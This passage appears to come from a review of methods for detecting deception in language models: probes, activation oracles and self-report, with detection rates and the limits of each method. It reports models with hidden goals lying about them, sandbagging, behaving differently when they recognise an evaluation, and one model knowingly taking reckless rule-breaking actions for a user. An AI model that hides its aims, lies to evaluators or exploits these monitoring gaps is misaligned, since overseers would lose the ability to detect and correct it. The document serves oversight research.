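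More recent probes still miss many lies. In additional results on models with hidden goals, *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares three ways of detecting false answers about those goals. On this task, the two methods that use the model's internal activity did hardly better than a method based on asking the model whether it had answered truthfully. With a cut-off that wrongly flags at most 2% of honest answers, the typical detection rate was 43% for an activation oracle (a model trained to describe another model's internal activity), 40% for a probe, and 39% for the method based on asking.

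As with the AI tools that read transcripts, most flags will be wrong if lies are rare. If 1% of a model's answers were lies, only about 18% of the activation oracle's flags would be right. The lack of a flag is also weak evidence of honesty, because it would lower the probability of a lie only from, say, 10% to about 6%. The researchers set the cut-off for each model using answers they knew to be honest. An evaluator of an unfamiliar model has no such answers unless it can find questions on which the model has nothing to hide.

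Probes can also be wrong because the labels used to build them are wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) finds that Llama 3.3 70B, which most of these games use, is unreliable when it answers questions about itself, both before and after researchers gave it a hidden objective. When the model falsely denies something, it may therefore be mistaken about itself rather than lying, and a probe fitted to such answers may learn to detect something other than deception.

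Labels on internal features can mislead in a similar way. When Taylor and colleagues examined the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with a sparse autoencoder, the most active feature during tests had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. An evaluator who saw the same feature active in a model suspected of sandbagging might have taken it for a hidden refusal.

An internal signal is stronger evidence when changing it also changes the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which weakening or strengthening the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness shifted safety-related behaviour. This is good evidence that recognising an evaluation affects behaviour, but it does not show what the model is trying to achieve. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 indicates that the model was aware it was breaking rules while it took some reckless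 actions for a user. This rules out simple ignorance in those cases, but the model may have been trying only to finish the user's task.

For now, an internal signal alone can justify further tests but cannot establish that a model has bad aims. An evaluator can rely on the signal more if it has appeared in known cases of concealment in the same model and does not appear when the model gives honest but odd answers. To conclude anything about aims, the evaluator also needs evidence that the model's behaviour changes with what it stands to gain or lose.
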